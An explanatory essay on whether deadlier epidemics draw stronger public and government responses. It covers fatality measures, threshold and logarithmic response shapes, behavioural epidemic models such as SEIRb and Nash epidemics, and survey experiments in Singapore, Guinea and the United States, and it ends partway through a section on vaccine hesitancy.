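# How the Lethality of a Disaster Affects Public and Government Response

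## What counts as severity and what counts as a response

Researchers in public health, psychology and political science study whether deadlier disasters draw stronger reactions from governments and the public. COVID-19, for example, killed roughly 0.5% of the people it infected. If it had killed 5%, would more people have complied with requests to stay home and wear masks, and would governments have ordered more? Most people's first guess is yes, but that leaves open how much stronger the response would have been, how long it would have lasted, and whether any of it would have remained in law or in budgets after the deaths stopped. The answer also depends on what "deadlier" and "response" mean, because each word covers several things that can change independently.

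### Lethality and death toll

Lethality is how likely an event or disease is to kill each person it reaches. For an infection, the most direct measure is the infection fatality rate (IFR), the share of all infected people, diagnosed or not, who die. The case fatality rate (CFR) is the share of diagnosed people who die. It is usually higher than the IFR because mild cases often go undiagnosed. The death toll is the total number of people killed, which depends on both lethality and how many people the event or disease reaches.

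A less lethal disease can kill more people if it infects enough of them. Suppose disease A has an IFR of 5% and infects 100,000 people before it dies out, killing 5,000. Disease B has an IFR of 0.5% and infects 20 million, killing 100,000. Disease A is ten times as lethal but kills a twentieth as many people. SARS, a coronavirus disease that reached 26 countries in 2003, resembled disease A. *Americans Understand the Importance of Social Distancing*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, gives it a toll of 813 deaths and a mortality rate of 15%. COVID-19 was far less lethal, yet by September 2021 the United States alone had reported 670,000 deaths, the figure the columnist Ross Douthat used in *What if the COVID-19 pandemic were 10 times deadlier?* (2021). World Health Organization (WHO) officials said in 2020 that the virus might kill fewer than 1% of infected people but was dangerous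 because it spread so easily, Health Policy Watch reported.

A tenfold rise in the infection fatality rate (IFR) means a tenfold rise in deaths only if the number of infections stays the same. If fear made people avoid each other, there would be fewer infections.

The 0.5% in the question is a rough figure. In August 2020, WHO's *Estimating mortality from COVID-19* (2020) put the IFR at 0.5 to 1%, based on surveys that tested people's blood for antibodies. Estimates of the CFR then ranged from under 0.1% in some countries to over 25% in others. Early in an outbreak, doctors see the sickest patients first, which raises the CFR, but some patients already counted have yet to die, which lowers it. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) matched more than 2,000 antibody surveys to estimates of total deaths. Its IFR for the United States falls from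 1.28% in mid-April 2020 to 0.75% in early January 2021, and the median country's falls from 0.47% to 0.31%. So 0.5% is about right for a typical country in April 2020 but too low for the United States on both dates.

Nobody had figures this good in March 2020. People and governments react to how lethal they believe a disaster is at the time, and governments may have to act to find out how lethal it really is. Sharma and colleagues write in *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response* that one reason for early measures is that slowing a new pathogen gives governments time to learn how severe it is.

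### Other kinds of severity

It is easy to confuse how quickly a disaster kills with how lethal it is. Untreated HIV kills nearly everyone it infects, but usually after years. In the *Interim Pre-Pandemic Planning Guidance* (2007), US planners expected a wave of pandemic influenza to pass through a community in six to eight weeks. A given number of deaths puts more strain on hospitals and gets more news coverage when it occurs over two months than over twenty years.

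The response also depends on who dies, which a single IFR doesn't show. The 2022 estimates for COVID-19 run from 0.0023% at age 7 to about 20% at age 90. The hypothetical increase in the COVID-19 question, from 0.5% to 5%, is roughly the difference between an infected 52-year-old and an infected 75-year-old. Douthat suspected that Americans reacted less strongly because deaths were concentrated among elderly people in nursing homes, whom the country already kept somewhat out of mind. *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (Qualls, Levitt and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2009 influenza pandemic as moderate for the US population as a whole, but with severe outcomes more common among children, young adults and pregnant women than among older adults. If people react more strongly to the death of a child than to that of a 90-year-old, which seems likely, comparing the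 two pandemics by death toll alone will be misleading.

Novelty can also make a disaster seem more severe, because people fear worse to come. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why events that technical experts rate as minor often cause strong public concern and large social and economic effects. Part of the explanation may be an event's signal value, meaning what it seems to reveal about future danger, as distinct from the harm it did. A new hazard that kills three people may have much more signal value than a familiar one that kills a hundred every year, because nobody can yet say how bad the new one could get.

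### Public and government responses

The public's response includes fear, compliance (how far people do what authorities ask or order) and support for rules, and one can be high while another is low. In a 2006 poll of 1,697 American adults that Qualls and colleagues cite, 85% said that their whole household would stay home for seven to ten days if one member had pandemic influenza. At the time, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, senior officials dismissed stay-at-home orders as infeasible. *Americans for quarantine not forced compliance* (2006) describes how Harvard researchers found that most Americans thought quarantine a good idea in an epidemic but would not approve of strong enforcement. People in places that SARS had hit were more likely to back enforcement.

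What people tell a pollster is also weaker evidence of a response than what they do. Polls during the 2009 pandemic found ordinary obstacles to staying home, such as lost income and insecure jobs, so a deadlier disease could frighten a warehouse worker more without keeping her home. Measures of compliance can also understate the response, because they leave out people who stay home because of the disease before any official asks them to.

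Governments respond with restrictions, money and law. The type of response affects how to measure it, because a government can increase its spending tenfold but cannot close a school any further once it is shut.

Both kinds of response can be either emergency or preventive. The emergency response is what people and governments do while the harm is under way, such as closures and distancing. The preventive response is the laws, institutions and spending meant to stop or soften the next event. A large emergency response does not guarantee a preventive one. Eighteen months into COVID-19, Douthat complained that preparing for the next pandemic was the one thing Americans did not seem to be doing. Preventive work can also begin when very few people have died. When US officials wrote their 2007 pandemic plan, they were responding to deaths they expected, mainly from H5N1 bird flu, which was spreading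 among poultry but had infected people only sporadically.

A warning event causes harm and shows that a larger harm of the same kind is possible. In debates about artificial intelligence, people call a warning event a "warning shot" if it falls short of catastrophe and might prompt action.

### Four possible shapes

If three disasters differed only in their death tolls (1,000, 10,000 and 100,000), the response could relate to the toll in at least four ways.

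The response could be proportional to deaths, growing tenfold whenever deaths do. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, treats this as a natural moral standard in *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), because if every life has equal value, saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one. He adds that a case can be made for a response that rises faster than deaths, since very large losses threaten a whole community's survival. The best evidence for proportionality would be a response with no natural ceiling, such as relief spending, that rose in proportion to deaths across the whole range.

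The response could flatten as deaths rise. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold rise in deaths adds the same amount, so the step from 10,000 to 100,000 deaths adds no more than the step from 1,000 to 10,000. The idea comes from the study of the senses. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber found that people notice a change in a stimulus only when it amounts to a fixed percentage of the original, and Gustav Fechner proposed a logarithmic law to describe this. S. S. Stevens later got a better fit with a power function, in which sensation grows as the stimulus raised to an exponent, typically below 1. With an exponent of 0.5, a light four times as intense looks twice as bright. If reactions to death followed the same rule, a death toll 100 times as high would draw a response 10 times as large.

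Some experimental evidence suggests that people value each life less when more lives are at risk. In one study that Slovic describes, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were. Someone who cared only about the number of lives saved would have given the same answer both times, while someone who cared only about the share saved would have asked for 174,000 in the larger group. The median of 100,000 falls between these, so both the number and the share mattered. The respondents were judging a hypothetical grant and were in no danger themselves, so it is unclear how far this applies to people living through an epidemic.

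People's response also seems to depend on whether they can compare the numbers. In experiments by Kogut and Ritov that Slovic reviews, people who saw only one appeal gave less towards treatment for a group of eight sick children than for a single child. When they had to choose between one child and the other seven, 69% chose the seven. People live through one pandemic at a time, which is closer to seeing a single appeal. Decision Research's *Valuing Lives You Can Save* sets out the hypothesis that concern sometimes rises with the number of lives at stake up to a point and then collapses, rather than levelling off.

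The evidence would favour flattening over proportionality if each doubling of the death toll, for example, added roughly the same amount of response. Limits on how far a response can go make this harder to test. If a government has already closed everything at 10,000 deaths, its restrictions cannot rise much at 100,000, and the data will look flat however alarmed its ministers are.

A threshold response stays low until severity reaches a certain level, then rises sharply. The US government once used such thresholds in a pandemic plan. *HHS ties pandemic mitigation advice to severity* (CIDRAP News, 2007) describes the Pandemic Severity Index, which the government introduced in February 2007 with five categories modeled on the hurricane scale. A pandemic's initial category depended only on its CFR.

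| Case fatality rate | Category | Measures for communities to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 1 | Voluntary isolation of the sick |
| 0.1% to 1% | 2 and 3 | The same, with household quarantine, school closure and distancing among adults at local discretion, for about four weeks or less |
| 1% and above | 4 and 5 | All of these, with schools closed for up to 12 weeks |

Officials placed the 1957 and 1968 pandemics in category 2 and the 1918 pandemic in category 5. Under this plan, a rise in the case fatality rate from 0.5% to 5% would have made a great difference, but a further rise to 20% would have made none.

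Under this scheme, missed cases can also push a disease into a higher category. If doctors diagnosed only 5 million of disease B's 20 million infections, and those 5 million included every death, its measured CFR would be 2%, enough for the top category, with an IFR of 0.5%. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had a similar problem in 2009, when severe cases were more likely to be counted. The index had also assumed that 30% of the population would fall ill in any pandemic. Qualls and colleagues explain that, for these reasons, the agency replaced the index with separate scores for clinical severity and for how easily the virus spreads.

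In records of actual behaviour, a threshold would appear as a sudden change with little movement on either side, but it could be hard to spot in national averages. If people start staying home at different points, one at ten local deaths and another at a thousand, the national total rises smoothly even though each person's behaviour changed suddenly. Researchers need data on individuals or single governments to distinguish thresholds like these from gradual responses.

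The remaining possibility is that lethality and response are unrelated. The television host Chris Hayes took roughly this view in the remark that prompted Douthat's column, when he wrote that ten times as many COVID-19 deaths would not have appreciably changed American politics. Evidence for this view would be similar responses to events with very different death tolls, along with some other factor, such as party loyalty, that predicted the response better than deaths did. The tolls have to vary widely because a sample of epidemics that all fall on the same side of a threshold will also show no relation, even if crossing it changes the response.

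### Responses also change the death toll

The response to a disaster lowers the death toll, so comparing countries or cities to see whether those with more deaths responded more strongly can give badly wrong answers.

A strong response may lower the final death toll, so comparing the two can hide the effect of deaths on government action. Suppose two cities face the same virus. One closes its schools and theatres after 5 deaths and ends the year with 200. The other waits until 500 people have died, closes for a shorter time, and ends with 2,000. An analyst who compares strictness with the final toll will find that the stricter city had fewer deaths and may conclude that deaths do not move governments, even though deaths prompted the closures in both cities. Real cases show a similar pattern. The *Interim Pre-Pandemic Planning Guidance* cites early analyses of American cities in 1918 in which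 prompt use of several measures was associated with lower death rates, though it calls the benefit unproven. In July 2020 Taiwan had 0.3 COVID-19 deaths per million people, a figure the economist Scott Sumner used at Econlib to argue that a strong response can keep even a very lethal disease from killing many.

Planning makes the problem worse. Under the 2007 guidance, communities would begin their measures once laboratories had confirmed a cluster of cases and the virus was spreading locally, before many people had died. A government that followed such a plan well would have a strict response and few deaths, because it would be responding to a forecast that isn't included in the mortality figures.

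The way deaths are counted can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Countries differ in how likely they are to detect and report COVID-19 deaths, as WHO warned. A government that tests widely may record deaths that a passive one misses, and so appear to have more deaths as well as a stronger response.

There are partial ways around this problem. Researchers can follow one place over time and check whether deaths rise before rules tighten. They can also run experiments that tell different people different fatality rates and compare their answers, but this only measures intentions. Comparing diseases by IFR instead of death toll also helps, because closing schools affects how many people catch a virus much more than it affects an infected person's risk of dying. But the IFR also depends partly on the society. The 2022 estimates differ more than thirtyfold between countries, mostly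 because some populations are older, and the fall in the median during 2020 suggests that treatment was improving.

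## Models in which people respond to deaths

The economist Scott Sumner argued at Econlib in July 2020 that if COVID-19 had been deadlier, far fewer people would have caught it, because fear would have led governments and the public to prevent more infections, perhaps enough to keep total deaths from rising. He suggested that COVID-19 might therefore have been the worst epidemic that could have hit the world that year. He guessed that society's demand for safety was "roughly unit elastic", which in an epidemic means that infections fall by about 1% for each 1% rise in lethality.

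Sumner noted that responses to COVID-19 had already varied widely. Germany's death rate was between a quarter and a sixth of the rates in Italy, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. If the virus had been five times as deadly, he thought, the Italians might have responded as the Germans did, and the Germans as the Chinese did. He argued that even if Germans are better at following rules, which might explain why Germany did better than Italy against COVID-19, this doesn't show how Italy would respond to something worse. Italy responded far more effectively in March and April than in February, and its culture had not changed in a month. He even claimed that if COVID-19 had been as deadly as AIDS, Britain would have had no more deaths than the roughly 45,000 it had by the time he wrote.

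The Italian example is better evidence than the German one because it compares a country with itself. But the virus was no more lethal in March than in February; Italians had seen more people die of it. The example therefore supports a narrower claim, that people respond to deaths as they see them happen.

### Objections to Sumner's argument

In the comments, a reader writing as Pajser imagined a virus that spreads through the air like COVID-19 but, like HIV, takes about a year to make people ill, and then kills all of them. Nearly everyone might catch it before anyone knew it was dangerous. Sumner agreed that this was a good counterexample. Another reader replied that no such disease has appeared in recorded history, which is a reason to think it improbable. Still, the example shows that the argument depends on deaths starting early enough to warn people.

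Sumner doubted that his argument applied to poor, densely populated countries with weak governments. He thought that in some of them no feasible response might prevent disaster, and mentioned the Black Death as a reminder of that possibility. But he thought Vietnam's success against COVID-19 showed that many developing countries could cope.

Suppose a deadlier virus would cause N extra deaths if nobody changed their behaviour. A commenter called BC objected that once people did change it, the number of extra deaths should fall between 0 and N, because precautions are burdensome and people would stop adding them before they had offset all of the extra danger. Sumner replied that this would be correct if epidemics were not so sensitive to small changes in behaviour. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects 1.1 others on average and shrinks if each infects 0.9, so a little more caution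 can prevent a very large number of deaths.

That reply explains why the last bit of caution is worth so much to society, but not why people would keep it up once deaths began to fall. If they relaxed, the epidemic would start growing again.

### The SEIRb model

Epidemic models can include changes in behaviour in two ways, which *Formulating human risk response in epidemic models* (LeJeune, Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues, 2024) calls exogenous and endogenous. In an exogenous model, the modeller specifies the changes directly, for example by lowering the contact rate on the date of a lockdown. In an endogenous model, behaviour depends on how the simulated epidemic is going. Only an endogenous model can be used to work out how people would respond to a deadlier virus, because in an exogenous model the modeller has to specify that response.

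Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, built a simple endogenous model called SEIRb. It divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious or removed (recovered or dead). The "b" stands for behaviour.

Without any change in behaviour, each infected person would infect R₀ others at the start of the epidemic, when everyone is susceptible. Once only a share s of the population is still susceptible, that number falls to R₀ × s. SEIRb then multiplies transmission by

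1 / (1 + αD)

where D is the recent death rate as people perceive it, and α is responsiveness, meaning how strongly a society cuts transmission for a given recent death rate. If nobody is dying, the multiplier is 1 and life goes on as normal. When αD reaches 1, transmission halves, and when αD reaches 9, it falls to a tenth. The multiplier covers everything people and governments do, from closing schools to staying home unasked. (The published equation also includes the weather and raises 1 + αD to an exponent that the modellers estimate for each place. The version here sets the exponent to 1.)

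Each infected person now infects R₀s / (1 + αD) others. The epidemic stops growing when this equals 1, and solving for D gives the death rate at which that happens:

D∗ = (R₀s − 1) / α

In this model, a society tightens its precautions until deaths stop rising. The death rate at that point depends on how contagious the disease is and how responsive the society is, but not on the infection fatality rate (IFR). The IFR only determines how many infections it takes to cause that many deaths.

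*Why Similar Policies Resulted In Different COVID-19 Outcomes* (Lim, Xu and colleagues, 2023) estimated responsiveness for 136 countries. In the median country, 0.09 daily deaths per million people were enough to halve transmission, so 1/α is 0.09. If R₀ is 2.5 and nearly everyone is still susceptible, D∗ is 1.5 × 0.09, or about 0.135 deaths per million a day, which is about eight deaths a day in a country of 60 million.

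| | IFR of 0.5% | IFR of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Daily deaths per million when growth stops | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Daily infections per million at that point | 27 | 2.7 |
| Cut in transmission | 60% | 60% |
| Deaths per million in a year at that rate | 49 | 49 |
| Share of the population infected in that year | 1% | 0.1% |

Both diseases require the same 60% cut in transmission to bring new infections per case down from 2.5 to 1, but the deadlier disease reaches 0.135 daily deaths per million with a tenth as many infections. If infections double every three days, it reaches that level about ten days sooner. Lethality therefore affects how early people act more than how much they eventually reduce transmission.

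These numbers are derived from the equation and depend on several assumptions. They are not measurements of how people responded to a deadlier virus.

The model's most important assumption is that people respond to the death rate and not to lethality itself. People may well take more care with a disease that kills one in twenty of those who catch it than with one that kills one in two hundred, even if both killed the same number yesterday. In that case α would rise with lethality, and the deadlier disease would kill fewer people. If people instead responded to the number of cases, and responded equally to a case of either disease, the deadlier disease would kill about ten times as many. Fatalism would also raise the toll, by lowering α. The model also applies only if the disease is deadly enough to provoke a response. With an IFR of 0.001%, it would take 13,500 infections per million a day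 to produce 0.135 deaths, and immunity would probably end the epidemic before precautions did.

### Delays and fatigue

Responses also lag behind infections, because people die weeks after they catch the virus and others need time to notice and react. Rahmandad and colleagues use separate delays for rising and falling risk, since people may take up precautions faster than they abandon them. Because of the delays, deaths overshoot D∗, people take more precautions, deaths fall below D∗, people relax, and another wave begins. If infections double every three days and the total delay is three weeks, infections could grow as much as 128-fold before people respond.

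The overshoot is the same for both diseases as long as most people remain susceptible. If lethality is ten times as high and infections are a tenth as common, deaths are the same, and so is the response to them. The deadlier disease follows the same curve of daily deaths, about ten days earlier. This fails if the delay is so long that much of the population catches the disease before anyone reacts. In the extreme case of Pajser's imaginary virus, almost everyone would have it by the time its victims started dying, and the death toll would be proportional to lethality.

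A constant α is harder to defend. In *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020) studied a separate model in which people react to deaths. It produced plateaus and waves like those in the real data, but it was wrong about when people would relax. People usually began moving around more before deaths had peaked. Adding fatigue and long-term changes in behaviour to the model could explain this.

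Fatigue does not necessarily end the response. *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026) models a population in which infections make people more aware of the risk and fatigue makes them less aware. With the model's standard settings, 1.6% of the population is infected at any time in the long run, compared with 5.8% if nobody ever becomes aware.

### How well the model fits COVID-19

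Including the response to deaths improved forecasts of COVID-19. Rahmandad and colleagues compared SEIRb with 61 models whose developers had sent forecasts of American deaths to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. As far as they could tell, only one of the 61 made behaviour depend on the simulated epidemic. SEIRb beat the median of all the forecasts and came second among the models that looked more than five weeks ahead. Without the response to deaths, it did worse than most of the others. However, the researchers built SEIRb after the events it was forecasting, and they acknowledge that hindsight probably helped.

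A very crude forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level also beat many of the 61 models over various horizons. We would expect this if people's reactions keep pulling the number of new infections per case back towards 1.

It's less clear that SEIRb has the right formula for how people react to deaths. *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) tested three models on the first wave of COVID-19 in nine places, including London, Bogotá and Jakarta. In one model, transmission fell as reported deaths rose, much as in SEIRb. Another moved some people into a cautious group, and a third used Google's data on people's movements. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, the model with a cautious group was the most probable in four places and the one with movement data in the other five. The model based on reported deaths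 wasn't the most probable in any of them, though it was among the more accurate on the timing and size of peaks.

The models also gave different estimates of R₀. For Santiago de Chile, the movement data implied 4.2, while the model based on deaths implied 1.8. If responsiveness were the same, the higher R₀ would make D∗ about four times as high, so 0.135 is best read as an illustration.

### Differences in responsiveness between countries

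Lim and colleagues wanted to explain why death rates from COVID-19 differed more than a hundredfold between countries whose governments had imposed similar restrictions. They measured restrictions with the stringency index, Oxford University's 0-to-100 score of how strict a government's rules were. Over periods of months, countries with higher average scores did not have noticeably fewer deaths.

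The SEIRb model could explain why average strictness ended up similar across countries. In the model, every country had to cut transmission by about the same amount to stop the epidemic growing, but countries differed in how many people died before they made that cut. A country ten times as responsive as another makes the same cut at a tenth of the death rate.

To estimate responsiveness, the researchers fitted α and the delays so that simulated cases and deaths in each country matched those reported from May 2020 to March 2021. The death rate that halved transmission ranged from 0.003 to 2.67 per million a day across the middle 90% of countries. With an R₀ of 2.5, D∗ would range from 0.0045 to 4 deaths per million a day. By these estimates, a country's responsiveness could affect its daily death rate far more than a tenfold change in the virus.

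They then checked whether the estimates predicted deaths over the following six months, which they had not used to make the estimates. In the 119 countries with reliable estimates, the correlation between responsiveness and later death rates (both on logarithmic scales) was −0.625. A regression on 46 countries with better death records controlled for age, income, hospital beds, the virus's initial rate of spread and average stringency. A rise of one standard deviation in responsiveness was associated with a fall of about two thirds in the death rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 85%. None of the other factors, including stringency, was a statistically significant predictor. They calculate that if every country had been as responsive as the top tenth, the world would have had almost 90% fewer COVID-19 deaths in the first two years.

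Part of the correlation may come from the method. A country that kept transmission down with few deaths gets a high estimate of responsiveness almost automatically, whatever the real cause, and if that cause persisted, the country would go on having few deaths. Undercounting creates a similar problem. A government that records only one death in ten will appear ten times as responsive as it is, and its later death rate will look low too. The researchers therefore limited the regression to countries without severe undercounting, and they got similar results with independent estimates of the true number of deaths. But the correlation of −0.625 and the median of 0.09 both include countries with poor records.

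A single number for responsiveness also combines the effects of government orders, compliance and voluntary caution. Lim and colleagues left out fatigue, vaccination and new variants, but the six months of later deaths in their study occurred after vaccination had started and while the Delta variant was spreading.

A society's responsiveness also takes a long time to estimate. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, generated artificial epidemics from SEIRb with known values of α and tried to recover those values from the data. With data from only the first wave, their estimates of the behavioural parameters were biased, even though they had perfect records and the correct model. This is less of a problem for Lim and colleagues, who used eleven months of data, but nobody could have made a good estimate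 in the spring of 2020.

The main limitation for studying lethality is that every country faced the same virus. Although the data can show that some societies reacted at a lower death rate than others, they can't show that a society would react at the same death rate if the virus were ten times as deadly.

### Models of individual choice

SEIRb describes how a whole society reacts but gives no reason why anyone in it would. Economists usually start from individuals who weigh the benefits of going out against the risk of infection. Dasaratha (2022), in *Virus Dynamics with Behavioral Responses*, has people choose a level of activity, q, at each moment. Activity is worth q − aq² to them, where a is a constant that makes each extra outing worth less than the one before. Without a disease, the best choice is 1/(2a). With one, everybody who has not yet recovered chooses

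q = 1 / (2a + Cβ × SI/(S + I))

C is the harm from being infected, including the risk of death, and β is the chance that an infected person passes the virus to a susceptible person when they meet. S and I are the shares of the population that are susceptible and infected. S + I appears because people in the model don't know whether they already have the virus. The second term in the brackets measures how dangerous it is to go out, and activity falls as this term rises.

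A milder disease does less harm to each person who catches it, but more people go out and catch it. Dasaratha proves that a slightly milder disease causes more harm overall at that moment if

Cβ × SI/(S + I) > 2a

where the harm is the number of new infections multiplied by C. When the two sides are equal, q is 1/(4a), exactly half its normal level. So the condition holds when people have already cut their activity by more than half. Since it takes two people to meet, contacts between them are then below a quarter of normal.

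This condition is hard to meet. Dasaratha simulated an epidemic in which an infection lasts 14 days and is as bad as losing six months of normal activity. With an R₀ of 2.5, roughly that of the original COVID-19 virus, the condition never held. With an R₀ of 7, an estimate for the Delta variant, it held near the peak and afterwards. This is because the condition starts to hold only when people cut their contacts to a quarter of normal. While nearly everyone is susceptible, they can stop an epidemic with an R₀ of 2.5 by cutting contacts to 40% of normal, but with an R₀ of 7 they have to cut them to 14%.

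The result is also limited to a small change in C on a particular day, such as one caused by the arrival of a partly effective treatment, with the number of people already infected held fixed. It doesn't imply that a milder disease would do more harm over a whole epidemic.

Dasaratha also models a disease that is more dangerous for some people than for others. In one simulation, half the population lose three months of normal activity if infected, and the other half lose six months. The high-risk half stop going out altogether when infected low-risk people make up about 20% of the whole population, and don't start again until that share has fallen to about 17%. A disease that became deadlier only for old people could therefore change their behaviour a great deal and everyone else's much less.

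### Why very deadly epidemics still reach herd immunity

*Nash epidemics* (Schnyder, Molina and colleagues, 2024) models a whole epidemic with no government intervention or vaccine. People look ahead and choose how much to distance, reaching a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. At any moment, they reduce their contacts in proportion to the harm of infection multiplied by the share of the population currently infected.

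If C is again the cost of infection, now measured relative to the cost of distancing, and C is large, the share of the population infected at the peak is about

2R₀(R₀ − 1) / C

and the share that never catches the disease is about

1/R₀ − 2R₀²/C

Once the susceptible share falls to 1/R₀, the population has herd immunity, and infections decline even if everyone behaves normally. As C rises, the last term shrinks towards zero, so the share that escapes infection rises towards 1/R₀ but never exceeds it. With an R₀ of 4, at least three quarters of the population eventually catch the disease, however deadly it is.

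This happens because people relax when infections fall. If more than 1/R₀ of the population is still susceptible when people return to normal life, infections rise again. Distancing can prevent the infections that would have occurred after the population reached herd immunity, but it only postpones the rest.

If nobody distanced, 98% of people would catch a disease with an R₀ of 4. With distancing, the formula puts the share infected at 83% when C is 400 and about 76% when C is 4,000. If C is almost entirely the risk of death, the second disease is ten times as lethal as the first and causes about nine times as many deaths.

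Fukuda, Kos and Wolf (2021), in *Epidemics with Behavior*, reach the same conclusion about herd immunity in a model where people consider only the current risk. If the disease spreads at all, the susceptible share still ends up below the herd immunity threshold. The result seems to depend partly on what people know. In the simulations in *Modeling adaptive forward-looking behavior in epidemics on networks* (2023), making infection more harmful reduced total infections only slightly when people reacted to how common the disease was in the whole population. The reduction was larger when they reacted to infections among their own contacts, because the people closest to an outbreak were the ones who withdrew.

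### Daily deaths and total deaths

The two models largely agree, even though deaths rise ninefold in one and lethality made no difference in the other, the SEIRb model. In the example with an R₀ of 4, raising C from 400 to 4,000 reduces the share infected at the peak from 6% to 0.6%. A disease ten times as lethal with a tenth as many infections kills the same number of people per day. The deadlier epidemic kills more in total because it lasts about ten times as long.

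The same thing would eventually happen in SEIRb. As people recover and become immune, s falls, and D∗ falls with it, reaching zero when s equals 1/R₀. With an R₀ of 2.5, this happens once 60% of the population has caught the disease. By then, 3,000 people per million would have died at an IFR of 0.5%, and 30,000 per million at an IFR of 5%.

How soon this matters depends on how strongly a country responds to deaths. At the median responsiveness, only 27 people per million catch the milder disease each day, so infecting 60% of the population would take more than 60 years. The gap appears much sooner in a very unresponsive country, where transmission halves only when daily deaths reach 2.67 per million. The table shows deaths in such a country if the death rate stayed at D∗, immunity were permanent and no vaccine arrived.

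| Time since the death rate reached D∗ | Deaths per million, IFR of 0.5% | Deaths per million, IFR of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,160 | 1,430 |
| 5 years | 2,740 | 6,490 |
| Eventually | 3,000 | 30,000 |

Sumner's claim is therefore roughly right for the first year, even in this country, but badly wrong if the epidemic runs its full course. Schnyder and colleagues say an early vaccine could change both people's behaviour and the course of the epidemic, but they leave that case out. A vaccine that arrived after a year or two would prevent most of the infections that people had postponed.

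Better treatment also makes it worthwhile to postpone infections. Later in July 2020, Sumner argued in *Two deaths delayed is one death denied*, on The Money Illusion, that distancing does more than delay deaths. Doctors had learned to use ventilators better, and the cheap steroid dexamethasone had reduced deaths by a third in one group of vulnerable patients, so someone who caught the virus in July instead of April had a better chance of surviving.

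A deadlier disease might also be easier to eliminate. In all of these equations, infections are a fraction of the population that can become tiny but never reaches zero, so the disease can always return. Real outbreaks can end when the last few patients recover without infecting anyone. In a country of five million people with median responsiveness, the milder disease would settle at about 135 new infections a day and the deadlier one at 13 or 14. Health workers could plausibly stop the outbreak by tracing the contacts of 14 people a day, which would be much harder with 135.

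## Experiments that vary how deadly an outbreak is

Experiments can vary lethality while keeping everything else the same, which isn't possible with data on a single virus. Researchers can randomly assign people to read about a disease that kills 1% of those who catch it or one that kills 10%, with otherwise identical descriptions. Any difference in the answers must then come from lethality or chance. In the few studies that have tried something like this, lethality tended to matter when people judged several diseases side by side, but it had little detectable effect when each person heard about only one.

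### Support for restrictions

Ozdemir, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Public Preferences for Government Response Policies on Outbreak Control*, surveyed 1,017 residents of Singapore in the first weeks of April 2020, when the country had very few COVID-19 deaths. Each person read five short hypothetical scenarios describing the early days of an outbreak and ticked the policies they would support. The scenarios differed in the numbers of total cases, new cases, patients who needed intensive care but survived, deaths, and countries where cases were rising fast.

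The fatality rate mattered more for policies inside Singapore than for policies at the border. The table scales the average effects up to a rise of ten percentage points in the fatality rate, for example from 1% to 11%. The scaled figures are correct only if the researchers measured deaths as a percentage of cases, as their design suggests.

| Policy | Average support | Change in support if fatality rises ten points |
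|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | 45% | +5.4 points |
| School closure | 56% | +4.8 |
| Working from home | 71% | +4.4 |
| Shutting public transport | 30% | +3.2 |
| Banning gatherings of more than 50 | 74% | No detectable change |
| Quarantine for residents returning from any country | 76% | +1.6 |
| Barring visitors from all countries | 65% | +1.3 (weak evidence) |

On this scale, a rise in the fatality rate from 0.5% to 5% would add only two to three points to support for a lockdown, even though the disease would be ten times as deadly.

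In the same paper, predicted support for a lockdown rose from 24% in the mildest scenario to nearly 100% in the worst. But the worst scenario combined a fatality rate of 10% instead of 1% with ten times as many cases and larger shares of new and intensive-care cases. The increase shows that people will back very strict rules in a bad enough outbreak, but not how much of their support came from lethality. Singaporeans also tend to trust their government, as Ozdemir and colleagues point out, so support might rise less elsewhere.

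People in Guinea disagreed about whether lethality should matter at all. Kpanake, Leno and colleagues interviewed 302 literate adults in the capital, Conakry, just after an Ebola epidemic that had killed 2,543 people in the country (*Acceptability of community quarantine in contexts of communicable disease epidemics*, 2019). Each person read 36 stories about a community under quarantine and rated how acceptable the quarantine was, from 0 to 10. The disease in each story killed about 10%, 50% or 90% of patients. The stories also varied how contagious the disease was, how many people had it, and whether quarantined people received food, water and medical supplies.

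In the sample, 18% of people rejected quarantine in nearly every story and 16% accepted it in nearly every story. Another 16% stayed near the middle of the scale throughout. Only the remaining half paid much attention to lethality. Among 14% of the sample, the average rating rose from 2.9 to 4.9 to 6.8 as the fatality rate went from 10% to 50% to 90%. Among the other 36%, it rose from 4.0 to 4.8 to 5.5. If nobody else's ratings changed, going from 10% to 90% raised acceptance by about one point out of ten across the whole sample. For the larger group, food and other support mattered more than three times as much as lethality, raising the average rating from 2.2 to 7.4.

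The steps from 10% to 50% and from 50% to 90% added similar amounts to these ratings, so the response looks closer to a straight line than to a logarithmic curve. On a logarithmic curve, the first step would have added nearly three times as much as the second, because it is a fivefold rise and the second is less than twofold. The even increases may be partly an artefact, since people who see three evenly spaced numbers 12 times each may space their answers evenly too.

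### Willingness to take a vaccine

Lethality had no detectable effect on willingness to get vaccinated in a large American experiment in which each person read about only one level of risk. *Hesitancy Toward a COVID-19 Vaccine*, by Thunström, Ashworth and colleagues, reports the experiment, which surveyed 3,133 adults at the end of March 2020. Participants read that either 1.5% or 10% of Americans who caught the coronavirus would die, and that the chance of catching it within a year was either 25% or 85%. Half also read that the White House put this chance 15 points lower than public health experts did. Everyone was then asked whether they would take a free, approved vaccine that protected 60 out of 100 recipients.

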